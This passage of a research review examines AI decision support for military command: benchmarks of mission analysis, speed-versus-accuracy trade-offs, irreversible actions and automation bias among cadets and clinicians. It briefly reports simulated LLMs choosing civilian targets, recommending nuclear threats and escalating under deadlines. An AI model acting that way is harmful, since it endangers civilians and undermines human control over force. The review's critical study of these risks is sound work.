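None of the runs produced a squad that could carry out the mission. In the three highest-scoring runs, the squad neither killed anyone nor lost any members. Corbett thinks the software stopped searching too early, after finding a mediocre solution.

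The scoring may have encouraged this. A squad earns 9.5 points in total for killing ten enemies one by one and destroying their squad, but it also earns 0.002 points for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy. If it makes one decision at each of an attempt's 5,000 steps, it can collect up to ten points by approaching without fighting. Under the published scoring table, a squad with no kills can earn points only by approaching. Different scoring might therefore help, although in the only run with any kills, which gave no points for individual deaths, the squad still killed just one enemy per attempt.

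Corbett doubts that reinforcement learning alone will work for small units and proposes starting from the leader's own plan. The software would then improve a reasonable plan instead of beginning with random movements. That could save a lot of time, but nobody has tested it in AGAMOTTO yet.

The other half of the system already works on a small scale. A leader can draw a route and watch the simulated squad follow it, which helps the leader estimate how long the move will take and at what range shooting might start. The simulated soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead, so any casualty estimates would be rough.

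Even a successful run of 3.5 hours would leave the leader only 2.5 of the six hours to check the result, brief the soldiers and get ready. The agents learn for one enemy position, so if the enemy moved in the meantime, the leader would probably have to start again or plan by hand.

### How good is the military judgement?

The language models in a system like Thunderforge have to analyze a situation before they can plan for it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before it writes any courses of action. Each model read ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and wrote a brief, which another model graded against a list of requirements written by experts. Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor, but the test does not cover Thunderforge itself.

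The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. The main group of 16 models included 58% of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They met only 31% of the requirements for saying what the commander would still need to know. Every brief also contained three to five of the serious mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A tired staff working overnight might also miss a lot, but there is no human score for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief.

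Other tests examine how models would use force. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The average civilian toll the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, on a scale built for the study. These models are now old, and Drinkall used them without military adaptation, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the large gap between the models is a good reason to test each one separately.

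In wargames that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The largest recent study of escalation, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crises between states, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers. The scenarios have no agreed right answer, so we cannot conclude from the rates alone that the advice was bad.

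When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A commander who asks once sees only one of several answers the model might have given. Asking five times in parallel takes about as long as asking once and would at least reveal the disagreement.

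Deadlines may also change the advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2's highest escalation level in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 850 means threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. Developers of software for time-critical decisions should still test whether mentioning the time limit makes the recommendations more aggressive.

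In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the human participants as well as the models chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first.

### Does more reasoning or discussion improve the advice?

More computing helps on exam questions, especially hard ones. Wunderlich and colleagues found that using 15 to 20 times as much computing raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easiest questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hardest, where more than four in five answers were still wrong.

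The evidence is much weaker for military judgement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high. The models wrote ten to a hundred times as much reasoning, which takes time, but some scores rose and others fell, none by more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief earns 1. Most failures were omissions, and thinking longer about the points already in a brief may do little to add the missing ones.

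Payne required the models to assess the situation and predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. Payne did not test the models without the written assessment, so it may still have made them less aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

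Discussion among AI agents may fail to correct biases, as it can in human groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. In the original experiments, talking to peers or advisers did not significantly reduce biases towards hawkish choices. In five of six comparisons, the effects in the simulated groups were in the same direction as in the human groups.

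None of these studies compares a team of agents with a single model on military planning given equal resources. MA-Bench could be used for this comparison, because it scores the brief regardless of how a system produced it. Until somebody runs that test, the best argument for multi-agent planning rests more on specialised tools and simulated enemies, as in the work of Huang and colleagues, than on discussion among the agents.

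### Persuasive errors and visible assumptions

Longer deliberation can make a bad plan more convincing. *DiscernBench* (2026) cites controlled studies in which extra agents amplified misleading arguments or settled into shallow agreement. Suppose all six convoy agents work from the same false assumption that the enemy's launchers cannot move at night. After three rounds, the planner has corrected problems with the fuel, escorts and timing, and has answered every objection from the other five. The false assumption remains and will get the ships sunk, but the commander sees a plan that five reviewers have approved.

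Defenders of deliberation reply that it produces a written record of assumptions, which a commander can inspect. A fast system may show only "send the convoy at 22:00", while a deliberative one can add that the plan depends on the launchers staying where they are. An intelligence officer with evidence to the contrary can then object. Payne reports that, during a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that the time pressure risked pushing its assessment towards worst-case interpretations. A human adviser who read this would have had good reason to question the recommendation.

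The models in that study wrote about 780,000 words for roughly 650 decisions, or 1,200 words per decision, which takes about five minutes to read. A short list of the assumptions that would change the ranking if they were false would be far more useful to a busy commander than the full text. The list would still leave out any assumption that none of the agents had noticed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a brief that mentions "willing regional partners" where the source documents name seven governments. The sentence reads well, so only someone who knew the documents would see what was missing.

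The written reasons may also not be what produced the recommendation. Staff can check this by changing one assumption, such as allowing the launchers to move at night, and running the system again. If the ranking stays the same, either the plan is robust or the system did not take the launchers' movements into account. In the convoy example, the check takes another 4 minutes and 40 seconds with two rounds, plus the time to work out which explanation is right.

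## When does a slower, better answer beat a faster, worse one?

Running the convoy planners again to test one assumption takes almost five minutes, and the commander has to judge whether the result will be worth the wait. Computer scientists worked out a general rule for this in the late 1980s and early 1990s:

*keep thinking while the expected gain in decision quality exceeds the expected cost of delay*

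*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarises Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's view that more computing is a waste if the delay would do more harm than the better answer would do good, or if no answer could change the decision. For example, a captain who will radio a warning to an unidentified aircraft whether it is an airliner or a bomber can send the warning before the crew identifies it.

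The rule gives different answers for the same software in different situations. Take a headquarters that has spotted a missile launcher. The longer the software plans, the more likely the strike is to work, but the launcher may drive off in the meantime. The chance of a hit is the chance that the plan works multiplied by the chance that the launcher is still there. With invented figures:

| Planning time | Plan works if the launcher stays | Hit, if the risk of leaving is 15% a minute | Hit, at 3% a minute | Hit, at 0.5% a minute |
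|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 65% | **47%** | 61% | 64% |
| 4 minutes | 75% | 39% | **66%** | 74% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 22% | 63% | **77%** |
| 16 minutes | 82% | 6% | 50% | 76% |

The best planning time is two minutes for a launcher that is about to leave and eight minutes for one that will probably stay.

The gain from more thinking is hard to estimate in advance. Developers can estimate it from earlier runs, which would supply figures like those in the second column. For some tasks the gain may be close to zero. Longer reasoning hardly changed the military briefs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded, so under the rule those models would have stopped early. Progress can also come in jumps. A system that considers only the next minute's gain will stop if that minute brings no improvement, even if ten more minutes would have produced a much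 better plan.

### Anytime algorithms

The rule is easiest to follow if the system has an answer ready whenever somebody interrupts it. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) proposed "anytime algorithms", which return a result whenever they are stopped and should return a better one if they have had more time. A route planner of this kind might start with the most direct course for the convoy, then move it away from the missile launchers, and then adjust it to save fuel, so the commander still has a route if planning has to end five minutes early.

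The convoy system from the previous section would show nothing for at least 3 minutes and 15 seconds, until it had ranked the plans. Its developers could make it an anytime system by displaying the planner's first draft after 40 seconds and the revised draft after about two minutes. This would take no extra computing. The display would have to mark the draft clearly as unreviewed, because somebody might otherwise act on it.

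A language model cut off in the middle of its reasoning may have produced useful ideas but not yet an answer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simple video games with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The interrupted model usually produced no usable move and scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a DeepSeek model that answers without long reasoning scored 0.39.

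### StreamDecisionBench

Much command software maintains a standing decision, such as which contact is the most dangerous or which fighter covers which sector, rather than making a one-time decision, such as whether to strike a launcher. People act on the latest version of a standing decision until a new one replaces it. The natural measure for this kind of decision is in-force accuracy, the share of time the decision being applied is correct.

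In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) measured the trade-off between speed and answer quality for language models on civilian tasks. The models advised a programmer, guided a worker at an assembly station, supported a call-centre agent and controlled a speaker's slides. In one scenario, the model has to pause the call recorder while a customer reads out card details. If it gives the right instruction three seconds late, part of the card number is already on the recording.

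Each of the eight scenarios has 60 steps, and new information arrives at each step. The correct decision changes about 22 times per scenario. A program works out the correct decision from written rules, which the models also receive. Lin and Wang recorded the models' answers at two-second intervals between steps, then recalculated the results for intervals from half a second to eight seconds. The overall score averages these results, giving equal weight to each doubling of the interval.

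They also separated judgement errors from latency errors. A judgement error is a wrong answer to the current situation. A latency error is either an answer that was right when the model received the question but is now out of date, or a period at the start with no answer. Some answers are both wrong and out of date.

| Model | Accuracy ignoring time | Typical time per answer | In-force score | Main cause of lost time |
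|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 2.35 s | 49.5% | Latency |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 2.13 s | 52.1% | Latency |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 1.36 s | 55.5% | Latency |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 89.9% | 2.44 s | 45.5% | Latency |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 1.31 s | 30.9% | Judgement |
| Jev | 62.4% | 0.23 s | 58.5% | Judgement |
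| Perplexity Decider | 70.0% | 0.38 s | 63.4% | Judgement |

OpenAI's Astra gave only two wrong answers out of 1,440, but the answer in force was outdated 47% of the time. Jev, a small commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, was wrong far more often, but its answers were almost never out of date, and it scored nine points higher than Astra.

Answering faster improved a model's score only when its accuracy did not fall too far. Switching off reasoning made Terra 0.8 seconds faster and raised its score by more than three points, even though it made more mistakes. The same change made Luna 1.1 seconds faster but cut its accuracy by more than half, and its score fell by almost 15 points.

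The overall score also hides a change of leader:

| New information every | Correct decision changes about every | Astra | Terra, no reasoning | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 seconds | 23.2% | 41.4% | **56.7%** |
| 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 52.1% | **61.3%** | 59.5% |
| 4 seconds | 11 seconds | **75.2%** | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| 8 seconds | 22 seconds | **87.5%** | 76.7% | 61.6% |

Jev's lead over Astra in the overall score comes from the fastest conditions. If the average starts at one second instead of half a second, Astra is slightly ahead. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to work out whether a fast model or an accurate one is better at a given pace, but not which is better in general.

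Applying these results to military command is an inference. Lin and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, each lasts a few minutes at most, and written rules determine a single correct decision. No such rules settle a captain's threat ranking, and an enemy may be trying to make it wrong. The response times also include delay from an internet connection that a ship might not have. The basic mechanism should still apply, because answers go out of date during an air battle for the same reason as during a phone call.

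### The 13-second crossover

Lin and Wang's results follow a simple approximation fairly closely:

*in-force accuracy ≈ untimed accuracy × (1 − changes per second × latency)*

Each time the correct decision changes, the old one stays in force until the new answer arrives. If the correct decision changes every 20 seconds and an answer takes five seconds, the decision in force is out of date a quarter of the time.

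Now compare a slow system that is right 99.9% of the time and takes 5 seconds with a fast one that is right 62% of the time and takes 0.25 seconds. With *c* changes per second, they do equally well when

0.999 × (1 − 5*c*) = 0.62 × (1 − 0.25*c*)

This gives *c* = 0.078, or about one change every 13 seconds. The slow system is right more often than the fast one if the situation changes less often than that. With one change a minute, the slow system is right 92% of the time and the fast one 62%. With one change every six seconds, the slow system is right 17% of the time and the fast one 59%.

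For any two systems, the crossover is

*(slow accuracy × slow latency − fast accuracy × fast latency) ÷ (slow accuracy − fast accuracy)*

For Astra and Jev, which took an average of 2.5 and 0.25 seconds to answer, this predicts that Astra does better once the correct decision stays the same for more than about six seconds. The measurements are consistent with this, with Jev ahead when the correct decision changed every five seconds and Astra ahead when it changed every eight.

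The crossover can come much later for military planning. If a team of agents needs 4 minutes and 40 seconds to produce a plan that is right 90% of the time, and a quick tool needs eight seconds to produce one that is right 70% of the time, the agents are the better choice only if the situation stays the same for more than about 20 minutes on average. These accuracy figures are invented, but they illustrate that a modest gain in quality can justify the wait only when the situation is very stable.

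The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- **The latency is constant and shorter than every interval between changes.** If the situation changes every four seconds and an answer takes five, the formula gives a negative accuracy.
- **A new analysis starts at once when something changes.** A system that must finish its current analysis first takes, on average, one and a half times as long to catch up. If this applies to both systems, the crossover moves from 13 seconds to 19.
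- **Errors are no more common after a change.** This was not true of every model. With low reasoning, Luna was wrong 11.2% of the time close to a change and 4.6% of the time further away.
- **Outdated wrong answers rarely become right by luck.** In the benchmark, this happened at most 1.4% of the time.
- **Every second of error does equal harm.** This is reasonable for a map label but not for a missile launch.

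A human check adds the same delay to both systems, which moves the crossover later by that amount. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each new answer, the crossover moves from 13 seconds to 43. At the new crossover, both systems have a correct decision in force only 18% of the time. Nobody can usefully approve every update when the situation changes this quickly, which is one reason forces grant some authority in advance.

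### Games against the clock

Other recent tests show the same trade-off. The test closest to military command is a wargame that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for language models in *Beyond Scaling*. Two models command equal forces on a map of hexagons, and each sees only what its own units can see. When the models took turns with no time limit, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match, while a version of Kimi-K2 without extended reasoning won 14% of its matches. When the game ran in real time, reasoning models often lost to faster ones because their orders came too late.

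In *Gaia2* (2026), a test from Meta in which an assistant's surroundings change while it works, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, at 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best balance between speed and answer quality differed between a fighting game and financial trading. A commander should therefore be wary of a tool with one fixed speed for every task.

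Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that always planning at length and always answering quickly both fail. Their games move on at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished thinking. As they cut the time per move to an eighth, the score of a model that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The time limit did not affect a model that always answered quickly, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

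A model can also learn when to stop thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on games in which the world keeps moving, starting slowly and then speeding up. They tested it on a version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and return. At the highest speed:

| Training | Won | Lost through a wrong move | Lost by acting too late |
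|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for each move | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| The model learns when to stop | 69% | 12% | 19% |

The model that trained without time pressure never chose a bad move, but cars hit the frog while it was thinking. The model with the fixed limit always moved in time but often moved under a car. The third model thought longer when it was safe. Part of the gain came from showing the model new information while it was still reasoning. In the game Snake, doing this at the slowest of three test speeds raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94.

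The games are simple and the model is far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about command software. The training method also requires an environment whose speed the researchers can control. A force could train a model in a simulator, but the model might then learn the simulator's pace instead of the enemy's.

### Combining fast and slow systems

A force can sometimes use a fast answer at once and let a slower system correct it. Lin and Wang calculated how their models would have scored if paired this way. The best pair, Perplexity Decider corrected by Astra, scored 69.5%, compared with 63.4% and 49.5% for the two alone. This pair still had a wrong or outdated decision in force almost a third of the time. The researchers recorded the two models separately, so a real pair that shared a computer might be slower.

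Corrections can do harm if they arrive late. Suppose the fast system labels an aircraft "unknown", then detects it turning towards the ship and changes the label to "hostile". Two seconds later, the slow system finishes analysing the earlier data and changes the label back. In the benchmark, when new information came every second, letting a slower model overwrite newer answers in this way cut Jev's accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4%. The remedy is to accept a correction only if it uses information at least as recent as the answer it replaces. This prevented the loss, but at that speed almost no corrections qualified, and accuracy stayed at 56.7%.

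The fast system also has to be accurate enough on its own. Kev-4B, a small open model, was right only 22% of the time. It scored 44% when Terra corrected it, but Terra alone scored 55%. Kev-4B's wrong answers kept replacing Terra's correct ones.

Wen and colleagues combined the systems more closely by having a fast model read a slow model's unfinished notes before choosing each move, while the slow model plans continuously. As the time per move shrank, this pair's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, a much smaller drop than the slow planner's. For an air defence crew, the equivalent would be a quick threat ranking that takes account of an unfinished analysis of what the enemy is trying to do.

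A simpler division of work gives the slow system only the questions whose answers change slowly. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a small language model gives strategic advice every five seconds while a faster program controls each movement. The study does not establish whether a model that small gives better advice than chance.

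The fast system could also handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the slow system. Suppose the fast system would label 62 of 100 contacts correctly on its own, but it keeps 60 and passes on 40. If its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, it might label 54 of the 60 correctly. The slow system labels the other 40 correctly, for a total of 94, and 60 contacts get an answer in a quarter of a second. If the fast system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it will label only 37 of the 60 correctly, for a total of 77. An overconfident system, like the Air Force's experimental targeting AI, would pass on very few of the contacts it would mislabel.

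Slow systems can also do their work before the decision is needed. While the convoy is still in port, agents could prepare plans for events such as a missile launch from the northern shore, a minefield or a damaged escort. At 4 minutes and 40 seconds each, 20 plans take about an hour and a half. When something happens, the staff only has to recognise which plan applies, and that may take seconds.

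Events may not match any of the prepared plans. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this approach by having a model write a program in advance to choose each move in a game. The program helped in a road-crossing game, where a simple procedure works, but did worse than choosing moves directly in Snake and in a cooking game with a partner whose behaviour changes. An enemy's behaviour can also change, so prepared plans probably work best for the parts of a problem that physics or the force's own procedures determine, such as which interceptor can reach which area.

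### When the correction comes too late

All the combinations that act on a quick answer first depend on being able to change it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an AI agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. Applied to the warship:

| Kind of action | Example | If a better answer arrives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Search the intelligence database | There is nothing to undo |
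| Reversible | Point a camera at the aircraft | Point it back |
| Compensable | Order an airliner to change course | Send a second message, though the flight will be late |
| Irreversible | Shoot the aircraft down | Nothing restores the aircraft |

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with a later instruction, no method can fully satisfy that instruction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a better planner cannot solve the problem. Developers have to delay the irreversible step or replace it with a reversible one.

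In-force accuracy barely reflects this danger. Suppose a fast system labels an airliner "hostile" and the ship fires at once. Five seconds later, the slow system corrects the label. If every other label that hour was right, in-force accuracy for the hour is 99.9%, even though the airliner was destroyed. Lin and Wang acknowledge that one-time actions, such as submitting a payment, need a different measure. For missile launches, that measure would have to count wrong launches and missed attacks separately, since a commander may accept far more of one than of the other.

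Software can block an irreversible action until the slower check is complete. *MemTX* (2026) describes such a gate for office agents. It blocks a customer's refund until the agent has settled whether the customer is entitled to it, but lets reversible actions go ahead. Similarly, a quick "hostile" label on the warship could be enough to turn the cameras and alert a fighter immediately, but not to release a missile. Such gates are needed all the more because very few systems can undo an effect on the outside world, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks.

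A captain cannot wait indefinitely for a check before firing, because letting a missile hit the ship is also irreversible. If the captain has 60 seconds to decide and the slow check takes five seconds, waiting for it uses little of that time. If the check takes more than three minutes, it will not finish in time, and the captain has to act on the best answer available. The check is therefore worth building into the procedure only if it reliably finishes before the captain has to decide.

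### Recognising one workable option

Experienced commanders often do not compare options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. The officer weighed options against one another at only 18. The officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

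The central claim of Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model is that experience lets people "generate a plausible option as the first one they consider" (Gary Klein, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*). An expert whose first idea is usually workable therefore gains little by continuing to search for a second one during a fire.

Recognition also includes noticing when something does not fit. One fire officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The fire had been in the basement. The officer called it a "sixth sense", but the researchers think the officer was reacting to the unusual combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water.

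Klein and colleagues studied how experts decide and did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. They relied on memories of incidents, some of them more than five years old, and had to suggest alternatives to some officers, who insisted that there had been no choice to make. And unlike a fire, an enemy who knows what a commander expects can set up a decoy to match it.

An experienced battle manager on a familiar task may therefore not need a tool that produces ten options. Checking all ten could take 20 minutes, and the battle manager may have had a workable plan in mind within one minute. It would be more useful if the battle manager could enter that plan and the software checked it against the fuel, the weather and the rules of engagement, then reported what would make it fail. The software could show its own options only if the plan fails the check. It could also point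 out facts that do not fit the battle manager's reading of the situation, as the quiet room did not fit the fire officer's.

None of the fire officers chose from a list supplied by somebody else, but this is weak evidence against such lists, because nobody offered them one. Officers compared options more often when facing one unfamiliar problem, a fire at an oil pumping station that lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. They did so in 8 of 22 decisions there, against 10 of 134 elsewhere, and eventually called in consultants. The battle managers in DASH-3 were in a similar position. People without relevant experience have no reliable first idea for software to check, so they have more to gain from several good alternatives, if they have time to read them.

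## Can people check AI recommendations properly when time is short?

A battle manager who reads the software's options can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Either bias can lead a captain to fire at an airliner. The captain might commit an error of commission by believing a wrong "hostile" label, or show algorithm aversion by disbelieving a correct "airliner" label.

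*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

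Clinicians also sometimes trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that trust sometimes collapsed after an error even though the software was performing as well as expected.

### Time pressure, workload and rank

A deadline makes it tempting to accept advice because checking it takes time. But changing one's mind also takes time, so a deadline may also make people keep their own first answer. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the time allowed, and none appears to have used military personnel.

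In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether both pictures showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. Even with its help, they were less accurate on average than the system alone, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell at every time limit. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how a deadline affects people's ability to catch them. The time limit applied to looking at the faces, which disappeared before the advice came, so the task is more like judging a radar contact that has faded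 than reading a report in a hurry.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone followed incorrect AI advice. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger. The AI also made up for some of the accuracy that the pathologists lost when they had to hurry, so removing it would not clearly have helped.

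Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people first decided alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to accept it. Time pressure may make people stick with whichever judgement came first, their own or the AI's. The face-matching result does not fit this explanation neatly, because those participants also answered first, though they probably had little confidence in their answers after a two-second look.

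*Offloading Score* (2026) also varied the time allowed, giving programmers one or four hours to build an application with AI tools. It used this difference to validate a measure of reliance on AI, assuming that time pressure increases reliance, so it is not independent evidence for that assumption.

Workload probably matters mainly because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. An officer can check a missile's range against a table in seconds, but may need hours to find out who is inside a building. An officer with 100 buildings to approve therefore has a strong reason to trust the AI's label for each one.

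There is less evidence about rank. Hawkins and Kott argued in a Modern War Institute commentary, without offering data, that inexperienced decision makers may lean on AI while experienced ones may reject it, even though the experienced ones might gain more from an unfamiliar idea. The radiology result supports their point about inexperienced people, but experience is not the same as rank. A junior officer may also approve a recommendation because a superior wants it approved, not because of automation bias.

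### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

The main series of military experiments began with Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. After each answer, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people with a little knowledge of AI being overconfident in it. Since half of the advice was right, changing an answer was often correct, so the curve shows reliance on the advice more than bias.

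*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each person judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds for each, or seven in the harder rounds. The study randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Some rounds included no advice.

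The analysis of errors covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

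The public deferred to wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets did. The cadets were also better at the task, but the difference in deference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figure probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to change the answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine, one would expect about 520 rounds with advice in total, and the analysis covers 516. The measure of automation bias, by contrast, leaves out cases where wrong advice confirmed a mistake the person had already made.

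The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot establish this because the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also cannot show how time pressure affected performance, because the shorter limit always came with harder images.

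Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, far more than any force would tolerate in a real tool. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Cadets who had seen a planning tool get 97% of its plans right might check the next plan less carefully.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, points more towards aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by a co-author of that study, reports that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre likewise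 suggest that people sometimes disregard an AI tool's data.

People may trust software less than they trust a colleague and still trust both too much. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raises another concern, that personnel may be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

### Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew rejected the system's output,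 but "misread" may be more accurate, since nobody seems to have seen the correct data and decided against it.

The Navy's inquiry found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time, someone could have read the altitude twice and seen that it was rising. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to make that check, and the captain, busy with the boats, relied on the crew's reports. The inquiry recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, which could have helped even with no extra time.

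During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the errors partly to the Army's policies. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training stressed rote drills over judgement. In some of the incidents, a person still had to confirm the shot and approved firing on a misidentified track.

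According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew that hit the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the Tornado, even if the crew had done nothing else. But a crew that waits whenever it is unsure will sometimes delay firing at a real missile.

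Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in an early-warning bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he took about five minutes to decide that the reports were probably false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed any launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

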